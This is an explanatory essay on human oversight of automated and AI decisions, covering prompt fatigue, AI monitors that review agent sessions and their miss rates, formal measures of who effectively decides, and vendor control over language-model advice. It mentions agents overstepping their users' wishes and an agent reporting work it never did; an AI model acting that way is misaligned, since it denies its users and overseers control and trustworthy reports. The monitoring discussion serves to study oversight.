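| High threshold | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 |

Asking the user about every action works worst here, although it seems the safest rule. The high threshold leaves most of her attention unused, and five bad actions happen without her knowing. With the best threshold, she gets about as many prompts as she can read. That threshold has to change when she gets busier, so a company that sets one threshold for all its users will give some of them too many prompts and others too few.

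The example simplifies how people tire by assuming that a user reads 100 prompts perfectly and then stops. A real user probably skims more as the day goes on, and she may notice an alarming command even while skimming, which would make the low threshold look better than it does in the table. A long run of harmless prompts might have the opposite effect, because she might come to expect the next one to be harmless too.

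To reduce prompt fatigue, Anthropic introduced an optional mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, lets most proceed without a prompt and blocks those it classifies as risky. The company reported that the second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

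If 20 of every 10,000 actions overstepped the user's wishes, the reviewer would block about 17 of them, along with about 40 harmless ones, and let 3 through. Someone who approves everything would let all 20 through. Someone who reads every prompt carefully might do better, but would have thousands to read.

When an action is blocked, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. It turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so she learns about repeated blocks but not every risky attempt. This is a sensible use of her time if the blocks work, but the number of requests she receives is a poor guide to how often the agent tried something it shouldn't have.

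### Choosing what staff will see

A company that runs many agents needs a different arrangement, because its staff can't watch each one. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system in which a language model reads the sessions of the company's internal coding agents and passes suspicious ones to employees. The employees have the authority to investigate any session, but in practice the monitoring model determines which ones they open. The model's recall therefore limits what they can find, as the petition filter's did, and they could learn how much it misses only by checking randomly chosen sessions.

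Mittal and colleagues had to make a similar choice because they had 163,487 posts, too many to read by hand. They used a language model to find the posts that described an agent departing from its user's expectations, and they set its threshold high so that few irrelevant posts got through. Against human judgement on a test sample, 95% of the labels it assigned were right on average, but it found only 66% of what it should have. This setting was reasonable for a study of the kinds of failure that occur, and the researchers don't treat the 4,367 posts it found as a count of failures. However, a security team using the same monitor would miss about a third of failures.

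In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that an organisation needs to know how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate, just as it needs to know how many subordinates a manager can supervise. They give no number and say it will depend on the task. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that organisations running several agents should plan for. In the terms used above, every agent the company adds increases n without increasing c, which grows only when the company hires someone.

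Tomašev and his co-authors think that fixed checkpoints suit stable work, and that in uncertain conditions people should step in as needed. They want agents to notice when an instruction is technically acceptable but ambiguous enough to justify asking a human. But an agent in unfamiliar conditions may also be worst at judging whether it needs help, and they note that current models tend to be overconfident even when wrong. If an agent asks for help only when it is unsure, a person won't see the mistakes it makes confidently, whereas a fixed checkpoint doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

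Whether an action can be undone is a better guide to where checkpoints should go. Tomašev and his co-authors argue for stricter control of actions such as a financial trade, a database deletion or an email to an outsider than of a draft email. A monitor that reports an hour later is good enough for the draft, because an employee can still correct it, but for the deleted database it provides only a record of what happened. An organisation can therefore require approval for the few irreversible actions and review the rest later, which limits the number of prompts without relying entirely on a risk score.

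Even then, people will find some failures only by looking for them. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users scenarios of different failures, and participants thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than people who only found it plausible. The study recorded these opinions but didn't test whether anyone spotted a failure in progress. Still, the opinions suggest a cheap form of training, in which a company stages the serious failures for its staff before a real one occurs. An employee who has seen an agent report work it never did may think to check the next report, whether or not the monitor flags it.

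## Tests for who effectively decides

People can agree on every fact about a decision and still disagree about who made it, because "decided" has at least six reasonable definitions. Whether the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches decided those claims, for example, depends on the definition. They had the authority to deny the claims, and their names were on the denials, but the list of denials would have been the same whichever doctor signed it.

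The petition office provides four cases for comparing the tests. Suppose its software also recommends an outcome for each petition it passes on.

- A careful officer reads every file she receives and always ends up agreeing with the recommendation.
- A hurried officer approves every recommendation without opening the file.
- A deserving petition never reaches an officer. The filter stops it and it lapses.
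- A passive manager could change the filter's threshold at any time but never does.

### Six definitions

A person or a piece of software decides a case if it meets the chosen condition:

1. Authorisation: an office, a contract or a law gives it the right to make the decision.
2. Last word: it is the last to act on the case before the outcome takes effect.
3. Difference: the outcome would have changed if it had judged the case differently and everyone else had kept to the same standards.
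4. Variation: over many cases, its judgement explains most of the differences in outcome.
5. Options: it determines which cases and outcomes the person with formal authority can choose from.
6. Reasons: the outcome tracks its reasons, meaning that different reasons would have led to a different outcome.

| | Careful officer | Hurried officer | Petition stopped by the filter | Passive manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
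| Authorisation | The officer | The officer | The office, through its rule that unread petitions lapse | The manager, for the threshold only |
| Last word | The officer | The officer | The filter | Not the manager |
| Difference | The officer | The software | The filter, if the petition would otherwise have succeeded | The manager, for petitions that a looser threshold would have saved |
| Variation | The software | The software | The filter | Not the manager |
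| Options | The software chooses the files, the law the possible outcomes | The same | The filter and whoever set it | The manager |
| Reasons | The officer | The tool's designers, if anyone | Whoever wanted such petitions stopped, if anyone | The manager, if he would act on a reason to change the threshold |

Software has no right to decide and no reasons of its own, so it can meet only the other four conditions. For software, "judging differently" means only producing a different score or label.

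### Signatures and the last word

Both officers have the right to decide and the last word, even though one of them signs out of habit. Baum and Laux (2026) explain why in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call a person a "gate" if a process can't produce an outcome without her, and a "switch" if the process runs by itself but she can stop or change it. Someone whose signature is compulsory is a gate even if she signs automatically, so having the last word is a poor sign of control. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the same account and concludes that a gate passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

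A person's role also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. In the petition office, the officer is a gate for the 50 petitions she receives, a switch for the 150 she could pull out of the queue, and neither for the 800 that the filter stops.

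The manager never has the last word on a petition, because changing the threshold affects only later ones. But he may still be overseeing the process when he leaves the threshold alone. Baum and Laux argue that much of effective oversight consists of watching a process and choosing not to intervene, because the person would have stepped in if something had gone wrong. That describes a manager who reads a sample of rejected petitions every month and keeps the threshold because the sample looks right, but not one who never looks.

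### Whose different judgement would have mattered

If the careful officer had found a petition weak, she would have refused it. Every outcome therefore depended on her judgement, even though she always followed the recommendation. The hurried officer could also have refused, but she had no opinion of the petition that could have led her to do so, and she would have treated a strong petition and a weak one the same way if they had the same label.

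This definition runs into trouble when several things would each have been enough to produce the outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election that someone wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, yet it would be odd to say that none of them had a part in it. They therefore measure a voter's degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1),

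where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this voter's choice mattered. At 6–5, k is 0 and each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. At 11–0, five others would have to switch first, so each has 1/6.

If the filter stops a deserving petition that would have ranked too low to be read anyway, the filter's responsibility is 1/2, because one other thing, the petition's rank, would have to change before the filter's result mattered. The ranking's responsibility is 0, because the petition never reached it. Chockler and Halpern give the same values for two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy, whose rock breaks the bottle, gets 1/2, and Billy, whose rock would have broken it a moment later, gets 0.

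### How much of the variation a person explains

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, look at many cases together. They use entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and something certain has an entropy of 0. If Z is the outcome and Y is what the system produced, the human share is

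Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z),

where H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once one knows the system's output. If the output fully predicts the outcome, the human share is 0. If the outcome is independent of the output, the share is 1.

In the original petition office, which makes no recommendations, 50 of 1,000 petitions reach the officer. She grants 36, assuming that she refuses the ten undeserving ones. A petition therefore has a 3.6% chance of success, which gives H(Z) = 0.224 bits. Knowing whether a petition reached her removes all uncertainty about the 950 that did not. For the other 50, the chance is 72%, with an entropy of 0.855 bits. Her share is

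(0.05 × 0.855) / 0.224 = 0.19.

No petition succeeds without her, but her judgement accounts for at most 19% of the variation in outcomes. Taking the software's exact scores into account as well could only lower that figure. If one counts only the 50 petitions she reads and ignores their scores, her share is 100%, and a department could truthfully publish either figure.

In Douer and Meyer's main example, a weapon system classifies objects as targets or not, and a person always makes the final decision on whether to fire. If the software is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, the human share falls below 20%. The share is the same whether the person has to authorise each attack or can only stop it. The example assumes a perfectly rational operator, and Douer and Meyer had not yet tested whether people behave that way.

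*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tests a model that predicts how much a human contributes to a decision made with an automated aid. In two laboratory experiments, participants classified items with help from systems of different quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed and with how responsible they felt. However, participants who were bad at the task relied too little on a system that was much better than they were and contributed more than they should have, so a large human share is not always good.

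The measure has some odd results. The careful officer and the hurried officer both get a share of 0, because the recommendation predicts every one of their decisions. The passive manager also gets 0, since a threshold that never changes can't explain why one petition succeeds and another fails, no matter how many petitions it stops. And an official can raise her share by overriding at random. If software recommends grants and refusals equally often, and an official overrides 5% of each, her share is 0.29, whether she is the official who caught 38 of 40 wrong recommendations or the one who overrode every twentieth without reading.

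Entropy also can't be calculated from a single event. For an inquiry into one past decision, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose a separate measure of the person's share in the information. It compares what she should have believed given everything she knew (a) with what she would have believed from the system alone (s) or from her own evidence alone (h):

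D(a, s) / [D(a, s) + D(a, h)],

where D is a distance between two sets of probabilities. The hurried officer had only the system's information, so a equals s and her share is 0. If the careful officer's reading of the file pointed the same way as the software, and just as strongly, her share is 0.5. This separates the two officers, but nobody can observe beliefs directly. An investigator would have to work out what a rational person with the same evidence would have believed.

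### Who sets the options

By this definition, whoever controls the agenda decides. When the filter stops a petition, the officer cannot grant it. The manager keeps that restriction in place as long as he leaves the threshold unchanged, and the effect on the petitioner is the same whether the manager set the threshold or inherited it.

It is hard to know whose restrictions on the officer's options should count. The legislature decided who may petition, and the finance ministry decided how many officers the office can afford. Both restricted the options long before the software did. The definition is useful only with a further limit, such as counting only those who could have used the powers they had to change the options for this kind of case.

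### Whose reasons the outcome tracks

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for control. They developed these conditions for weapons but intend them to apply more widely.

*Tracking* requires a decision-making system, including its software and its people, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if they did. Good results aren't enough. In one example, a program seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A petition filter could make the same kind of mistake by learning to recognise lawyers' phrases. It would do well as long as lawyers wrote most of the deserving petitions, but it would stop a deserving petition from someone who couldn't afford a lawyer. That outcome wouldn't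 track anyone's reasons, because nobody wanted the filter to reject such petitions.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink.

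Neither condition requires a human to examine each case. If a law bars petitions about disputes that are still in court, and the filter reliably stops those and no others, the outcome tracks the legislature's reasons even though no official read the file. But an official may be present at every decision without her reasons affecting any of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong, if it tracks the reasons of someone with bad aims.

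In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to an AI agent that sorts a researcher's messages, drafts replies and declines low-priority requests. It handles dozens of items an hour, so she would lose the benefit of using it if she checked each one. They propose that she write down her values and limits in advance, inspect what the agent did, and revise the instructions. A student whose request the agent declines may never reach her, but the refusal can still track her reasons if the agent would have acted differently had her priorities been different.

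The passive manager has a standard set in advance, which is the first part of this arrangement, but may lack the rest. If he never looked at new evidence that gave him a reason to loosen the threshold, it would stay where it was. The outcomes would then track the reasons of whoever originally chose the threshold, who may have left years ago.

### Dividing the 64 failures

Of the 100 deserving petitions in the original example, 64 fail. The filter stops 20, the ranking leaves out 40 and the officer wrongly refuses 4. These figures count each petition only at the stage where it stopped, so they don't neatly divide responsibility among the three stages.

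Suppose that 15 of the 20 petitions the filter removed would also have missed the ranking's cutoff, and that the officer would wrongly refuse one in ten of any group of deserving petitions. In the table, the order of the stages changes but their standards stay the same.

| Order | Stopped by the filter | Stopped by the ranking | Refused by the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, ranking, officer | 20 | 40 | 4 |
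| Ranking, filter, officer | 5 | 55 | 4 |
| Officer, filter, ranking | 18 | 36 | 10 |

The same 64 petitions fail in every row. A vendor could make its filter look better by running it after the ranking. The officer couldn't read 1,000 petitions, but the last row shows that she looks accurate partly because the software stops most petitions before she can misjudge them.

The division also depends on what the software is compared with. The software leaves 60 deserving petitions unread, and the comparison determines how many of those count against it.

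| Alternative | Deserving petitions left unread | Difference the software makes |
|---|---|---|
| Enough staff to read everything | 0 | 60 more unread |
| Perfect software, same officer | 50 | 10 more unread |
| A random draw of 50 | About 95 | About 35 fewer unread |

None of these baselines is correct for every purpose. A petitioner may reasonably compare the office with one that reads everything, while a manager choosing between two products should hold staffing constant. The choice of baseline also affects whose decisions are counted among the causes. Even a perfect ranking could have put only 50 of the 80 remaining deserving petitions before the officer, so 30 of the 40 failures attributed to the ranking come from a shortage of readers, and the original division leaves out whoever set the staffing budget.

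*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) shows that the formula for degrees of responsibility depends on a similar choice, namely which alternatives the person doing the calculation treats as possible. Suppose that one voter controls a block of eight votes and another a block of three, and both back the winner. If each block must vote together, the smaller one can never change the result and has no responsibility for it. If the larger block could have split four to four, the smaller one would have been decisive in that case, so its responsibility rises to 1/2 even though the actual votes are the same.

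The number of failures at a stage also does not show how much repairing that stage would help. If the office replaced the filter with a perfect one, and the ranking still filled 40 of the officer's 50 places with deserving petitions, 36 would succeed as before. The 20 deserving petitions that the old filter stopped would now pass, but some would take the places of other deserving petitions.

### The argument that the system effectively decides

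The claim that software makes the decision in such offices is stronger when one sets out its premises.

1. Whoever actually controls which outcome results has effective authority over it.
2. A system controls an outcome if a different output would have produced a different outcome, and nobody judges the case between the output and the outcome.
3. A different output would have changed the outcome when an officer approves a recommendation unread, or when software stops a petition that an officer would have granted.
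4. Nobody judges the case in between in either situation.
5. The system therefore has effective authority in those cases, whoever has formal authority.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. The fourth premise is about how people work, and it is false for the careful officer. Planting errors or randomly withholding recommendations can provide evidence about it, but an agreement rate can't establish it. The third premise is false for petitions that would have failed anyway. If one treats the filter and the ranking as a single system, about 54 of the 60 deserving petitions they stop would each have succeeded if the officer had read it, and she would have wrongly refused the other six. This holds only for each of the 54 taken singly, because she has no time to read them all.

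The second premise is the most open to challenge in principle. Like Aghion and Tirole's measure, it counts influence over an outcome as control even if nobody intended that outcome.

### Software cannot decide

Someone who rejects the second premise may say that software can't decide anything, because deciding ordinarily means weighing reasons and being answerable for the choice, and a filter does neither. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definitions but accept that moral questions require considering intentions.

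The objection is right about the word, and changing the conclusion to "the software's output settles those cases" meets it. But the new wording doesn't make the hurried officer the person who judged the petition. Perhaps nobody judged it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can happen in the army. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take care of them, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person both understands the system and expects to answer for it. In the petition office, the supplier might know that the filter handles handwritten petitions badly, while the manager accepts responsibility and thinks it handles them well.

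### The human could always have looked

The right to open any file may give an official control over a single file, but it doesn't give her control over all of them, because she has time to open only 50. She would also need a reason to pick the right one, and a filter hides the title, the name and everything else that might have made her curious.

The objection is more convincing about blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who work with complex systems have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. In their example, a pilot fails to make a proper check and later cannot avoid a collision. The pilot had no control at the critical moment but may be responsible because of the earlier failure. An officer who accepts a job that requires her to sign 950 refusals unread is in a similar position, though she may have had little choice.

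The criticism that he could have looked is even stronger against the manager. It is fair because he could have ordered a random audit of the rejected petitions without opening every file himself.

### Accurate advice does not diminish the person advised

A driver who follows an accurate map still decides where to go. But the variation measure assigns people less responsibility as the advice they follow improves. In Douer and Meyer's example, the human share approaches 0 as the software becomes much more accurate than the person, even though she makes better decisions and can still reject the advice. This low share doesn't mean she has lost control, because if it did, people could keep control only by using bad tools.

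The objection succeeds for the careful officer, because she would have refused if the file had given her a reason to, and good advice doesn't change that. It is less certain to succeed if the recommendation changed how she read the file. Baum and Laux distinguish forming a judgement independently from forming it through the machine, and two people with identical roles can differ in this. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* reviews evidence that a system can shift a professional's attention and confidence while she remains responsible for the final decision. For example, an officer who sees "refuse" first may read the next 20 pages looking for grounds to refuse.

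Only part of the objection applies to the hurried officer. If she has good evidence that the tool is almost always right, following it may be sensible, and she controls whether to adopt that policy. But if she always follows the tool, she doesn't control the outcome of any particular petition.

The map comparison also assumes that the adviser and the person advised want the same thing. Douer and Meyer found that a rational operator relies less on software whose designers weighed the possible mistakes differently than the operator does. In one of their examples, the operator's share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the two standards differed enough, even though the software was three times as good at the task. An officer can't make that adjustment if she hasn't been told how the designers weighed a wrongly refused petition against a wrongly granted one.

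### Blame, prediction and institutional design

The most useful questions for assigning blame are who had a duty to decide, whose different judgement would have mattered, and what that person knew. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the responsibility they should have expected to have, given the information available beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The man with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Likewise, if the hurried officer knows that 4% of recommendations are wrong, she has a degree of blame of 0.04 for a wrong outcome each time she signs one. That seems negligible for a single signature, but after 1,000 she should expect to have approved 40 mistakes.

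What someone should have known may matter more than what they did know, because otherwise the passive manager could escape blame by never asking for an audit. Baum and colleagues go further and argue that a person who sets the terms for an AI agent must answer for what it does, even if they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Answering for an action means explaining it and responding to the people it harmed, and doesn't imply guilt.

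An override can also be reasonable and turn out badly. In 2011, the bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trading after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign in such cases, given how many warnings are false. They rate an action by comparing its expected value U with that of the best available action, U*, on the information available at the time:

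reasonableness = e^(U − U*).

Suppose investigating a warning costs 1 unit and ignoring a real one costs 20. If one warning in 50 is real, ignoring it has an expected cost of 0.4, less than the cost of investigating, so the rating is 1. If one in ten is real, the expected cost is 2 and the rating falls to e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The exact rating depends on the units, so an inquiry should give more weight to which action was better than to the size of the rating.

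The variation measure is the best of the six for predicting outcomes while a system stays the same. If Resp(Z) is close to 0, someone who knows the software's output can predict nearly every result without knowing who signs. The measure is much less reliable when the software changes. Although both officers have a share of 0 today, the careful one would catch many of a worse system's mistakes and the hurried one would catch none. An organisation planning a change needs to know whose judgement makes a difference, and it can find out only by varying the advice.

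An institution's designer should start with who sets the options, since that shows where a change could help people whom the officer never sees. The designer should also check whether outcomes depend on the right reasons, because a filter can be accurate on average and still turn away a group that the law was meant to help. Douer and Meyer intended their measure for comparing designs before anyone builds them, and it can show that a planned human role will have almost no effect. But a designer who tried to maximise the human share would prefer worse software or more arbitrary officials.

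Applying any of these definitions requires records from the whole process. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), a study of a municipality's plans for an AI recruitment tool, argues that a system is transparent to someone only to the extent that it can answer the questions they are entitled to ask. The question "Why was the candidate rejected?" concerns the whole process, including the criteria, the competition and the people involved, and the supplier and the employer may each hold only part of the answer. A petition office could start by recording, for every petition, the stage that stopped it, the threshold in force that day and who had last reviewed it.

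## How vendors, managers and governments control the filter

The officer in the petition office has lost much of her influence to people who never read a petition. A supplier designed the scores, a manager sets the threshold or leaves it unchanged, and the finance ministry decides how many officers the office can afford. In a real organisation, these three may work for different employers.

### From the front desk to the design office

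The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that officials who deal directly with the public, whom he called street-level bureaucrats, make policy in practice because they decide how general rules apply to particular people. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened to this discretion when the Netherlands computerised student grants and traffic fines.

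The grants office originally left almost every decision to its staff. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and could give a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes decided against students he had seen arriving by car. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But each step it automated needed standardised information from the step before, so officials had less and less to decide. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's answer. Under a 1986 law, the computer decided without them unless a student objected.

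The handling of speeding fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990, a driver could explain himself to a police officer, then to a prosecutor and finally to a judge. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. If a road sign had been missing, a prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine for that reason. The agency at first left its telephone number off the notices.

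Bovens and Zouridis call the kind of agency that results a *system-level bureaucracy*. The discretion in it belongs to the designers, lawyers and IT specialists who turn a law into software. They choose how to define vague terms and which databases to link, and each choice applies to everyone. A harsh official affected only the students who came to his desk, whereas the designers' formula for travel expenses applied throughout the grant system. (An administrative court rejected their reading of the law.)

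Bovens and Zouridis see advantages too, since a computer can't look out of the window to check who came by car. They cite Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support, because staff then relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the middle stage, where an official accepts proposals on a screen, may be the worst of the three. It is also the stage at which an agency can most easily claim that a human decides.

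Their account covers large agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of cases, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later extended it to organisations that use data science to direct their resources.

People other than designers also hold some discretion, however. In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) argue that discretion accumulates wherever people remain uncertain how the rules or the software will work. They draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state monopoly, where strict rules governed almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them considerable power over everyone else. In a grants agency, the equivalent might be a clerk who knows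 how to enter a household that the form has no box for.

Front-line staff may also have a limited number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models overrides as a limited supply that staff use up over time, and compares this model with records from a homelessness service. Override rates there were highest on Mondays and early in the financial year. A family that asks for help on a Friday may therefore be less likely to get an exception than an identical family that asks on a Monday, although the records alone don't show that families who asked on different days were alike.

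### Software as an unpublished rule

US federal agencies must usually announce a proposed rule and invite public comment before the rule can bind anyone. The law exempts rules about an agency's own organisation or procedure, but *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) argues that this exemption shouldn't always cover the software an agency's staff use. Courts look at whether an agency's action has a binding practical effect, meaning that it limits officials' discretion across cases, and software that officials have to use can do this without any written command.

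Talbert's main example is eCAT, a program that the Social Security Administration requires examiners to use when they first decide a disability claim. Its screens take the examiner through the five steps the regulations prescribe, and her answers become the agency's official explanation. If the regulations permit a line of reasoning that the screens don't offer, the explanation won't contain it. A court reviewing the case can't tell whether the examiner rejected that reasoning or had no way to enter it.

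One update to eCAT stopped examiners from using a particular rule to decide claims, and the agency made the change without amending the regulation. But Talbert says the update prevented *inadvertent* use of the rule, so it may only have enforced existing law. A better example is the risk-assessment tool used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE removed "release" from the recommendations the tool could make about detention, and Talbert cites a study that estimated this cut releases by half. If the estimate is right, changing the tool's options had as much effect as a new detention policy would have had, and nobody outside the agency had a chance to object beforehand.

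Talbert would apply rulemaking requirements to a system that meets three conditions: officials must use it for decisions about legally protected interests, it limits the reasoning the law permits, and it shapes the record courts review. eCAT meets the third condition, but the petition filter does not, because it leaves no record explaining why it stops 800 petitions each week. This is a serious gap, because petitioners whose cases leave no record are the least likely to discover the rule. The proposal also comes from an opinion article that names no court decisions, and an agency could reply that its software only organises individual judgements.

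Bovens and Zouridis proposed that parliament review how agencies translate laws into software, and that agencies publish their decision trees online. They also wanted hardship clauses, which would let people raise circumstances the software does not account for. The publication requirement would apply to filters as well as forms, whether or not they record individual cases.

### What a vendor's training rules out

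A government that owns its software can at least rewrite it. An organisation that rents a language model can write its own instructions, but it can't undo the vendor's training. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studies how much this limits the advice an organisation can get. Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, describes the limit as

D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ.

Here p₀ is how often the model recommends each option when asked neutrally, and p is how often it does so after the organisation adds its own context. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and κ is the largest shift that the vendor's training allows. This means an organisation can move the model's recommendations only a limited distance from the vendor's defaults.

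With two options, let p and p₀ stand for the probability of the one the model initially favours. Then

D = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

To reverse the recommendation, the organisation has to push p below ½. This requires κ to be at least 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the model starts at 90%, and at least 1.61 nats if it starts at 99%.

Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food company is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. Each model answered 50 times under neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, emphasizing shareholders' returns, a looming bankruptcy or a competitive threat. The table shows how often pressure reversed an initial majority of a model's answers for the option closer to vendors' published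 values, such as halting production.

| Model | Scenarios where it initially favoured that option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before post-training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after post-training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The best evidence comes from the two versions of Llama, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They have the same architecture but differ in post-training, the stage at which Meta trained the model to follow instructions and respect certain values. Because that stage combines the two kinds of training, comparing the versions can't show how much of the change came from the values.

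In a second experiment, both versions of Llama ranked five groups with a stake in a company's decisions. The version without post-training put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After post-training, those figures were 28% and 42%, but the overall ranking remained about as unequal. A company that used the version without post-training to avoid Meta's priorities would therefore get other priorities that nobody had deliberately chosen.

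Park's experiments don't establish the conclusion that better prompts can't solve the problem. Nobody outside the vendor can observe κ, and a test can only give a lower bound for it. If pressure moves a model from 90% to 70%, κ must be at least 0.15, but it could still be far above the 0.51 needed for a reversal. Park deliberately kept the prompts simple, whereas a company would normally supply far more detail about its situation. The models were also small, and larger ones may respond differently.

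A model that resists pressure may also be giving good advice. If it keeps recommending a halt to production while managers talk about shareholders, it protects the people who eat the food. But an organisation may not know in advance which requests the model will resist, and the vendor can change this with an update. Park recommends testing models by subject before buying them and repeating the tests after each update. The gap between GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggests that switching vendors sometimes helps, but neither model reversed its advice in any scenario about physical safety or honesty.

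### When everyone uses the same filter

A vendor's choices matter more when many organisations buy the same product. Suppose a deserving applicant applies to ten employers that each use a filter with 80% recall.

| Employers' filters | Filters that pass her, on average | Chance that all ten reject her |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent filters | 8 | 0.2¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million |
| Two independent products, five employers each | 8 | 0.2² = 4% |
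| Ten copies of one filter | 8 | 20% |

An audit of any one employer would show the same recall in all three rows. An applicant wrongly rejected by one filter can apply elsewhere if the filters are independent, but if all ten are copies, she will be wrongly rejected everywhere.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman use this difference to explain when arbitrary decisions are wrong. They argue that one employer who rejects people for a silly reason doesn't necessarily wrong them, since they have other chances. But if the same reason shuts someone out of most of the jobs she could do, she has a much stronger complaint.

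Employers can lose as well. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their recruiters. Suppose two firms choose in random order, each hiring one of the same three applicants. An algorithm ranks the best applicant first 60% of the time, and each firm's recruiters do so 53% of the time. When either gets it wrong, the best applicant is equally likely to be ranked second or third. If both firms use the algorithm, the second to choose takes the next name on the same list, and one of them hires the best applicant 80% of the time. If both rely on recruiters who make mistakes independently, the figure is 83%. Yet each firm has a better chance of hiring the best applicant if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

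Both calculations depend on how independent the alternatives are. Recruiters who went to the same universities and share the same prejudices may reject the same people even without software. Copies of the same product can also differ in practice; Workday says that its customers use different settings. Another advantage of a shared filter is that one correction can reach every employer at once, if somebody finds the mistake.

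### When such power is legitimate

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) asks who may hold this kind of power. He uses the term *algorithmic intermediary* for software through which people communicate or deal with one another, such as a search engine, a social network or a marketplace. Ordinary laws limit people's dealings from outside, and people can break them and risk a penalty, but an intermediary determines which dealings are possible. For example, an applicant can ignore a rule against telephoning the manager, but can't send a message through a website that has no message box.

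Human go-betweens, language and custom have always had some of this power. A go-between can treat each person differently but deals with few people, while a custom affects millions but nobody can change it at will. Lazar argues that algorithmic intermediaries combine the reach of a custom with the flexibility of a go-between. His example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to change Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts. One benefit, in Lazar's view, is that it is much easier to say who is responsible for an algorithm than for a custom.

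Lazar thinks any power over others needs justification, because it threatens their liberty, their equality and their ability to govern themselves together. It can be legitimate if its holders pursue justified ends, follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it. Suppose a supplier's engineer tunes the petition filter so well that more of the deserving petitioners succeed, and petitioners can see the criteria and contest mistakes. The purpose is good and the procedure may be too, but nobody with the authority to do so has asked the engineer to decide which petitions matter. On Lazar's view, good results can't make up for that missing authority. The office could supply it by having an accountable official who understands the criteria approve them.

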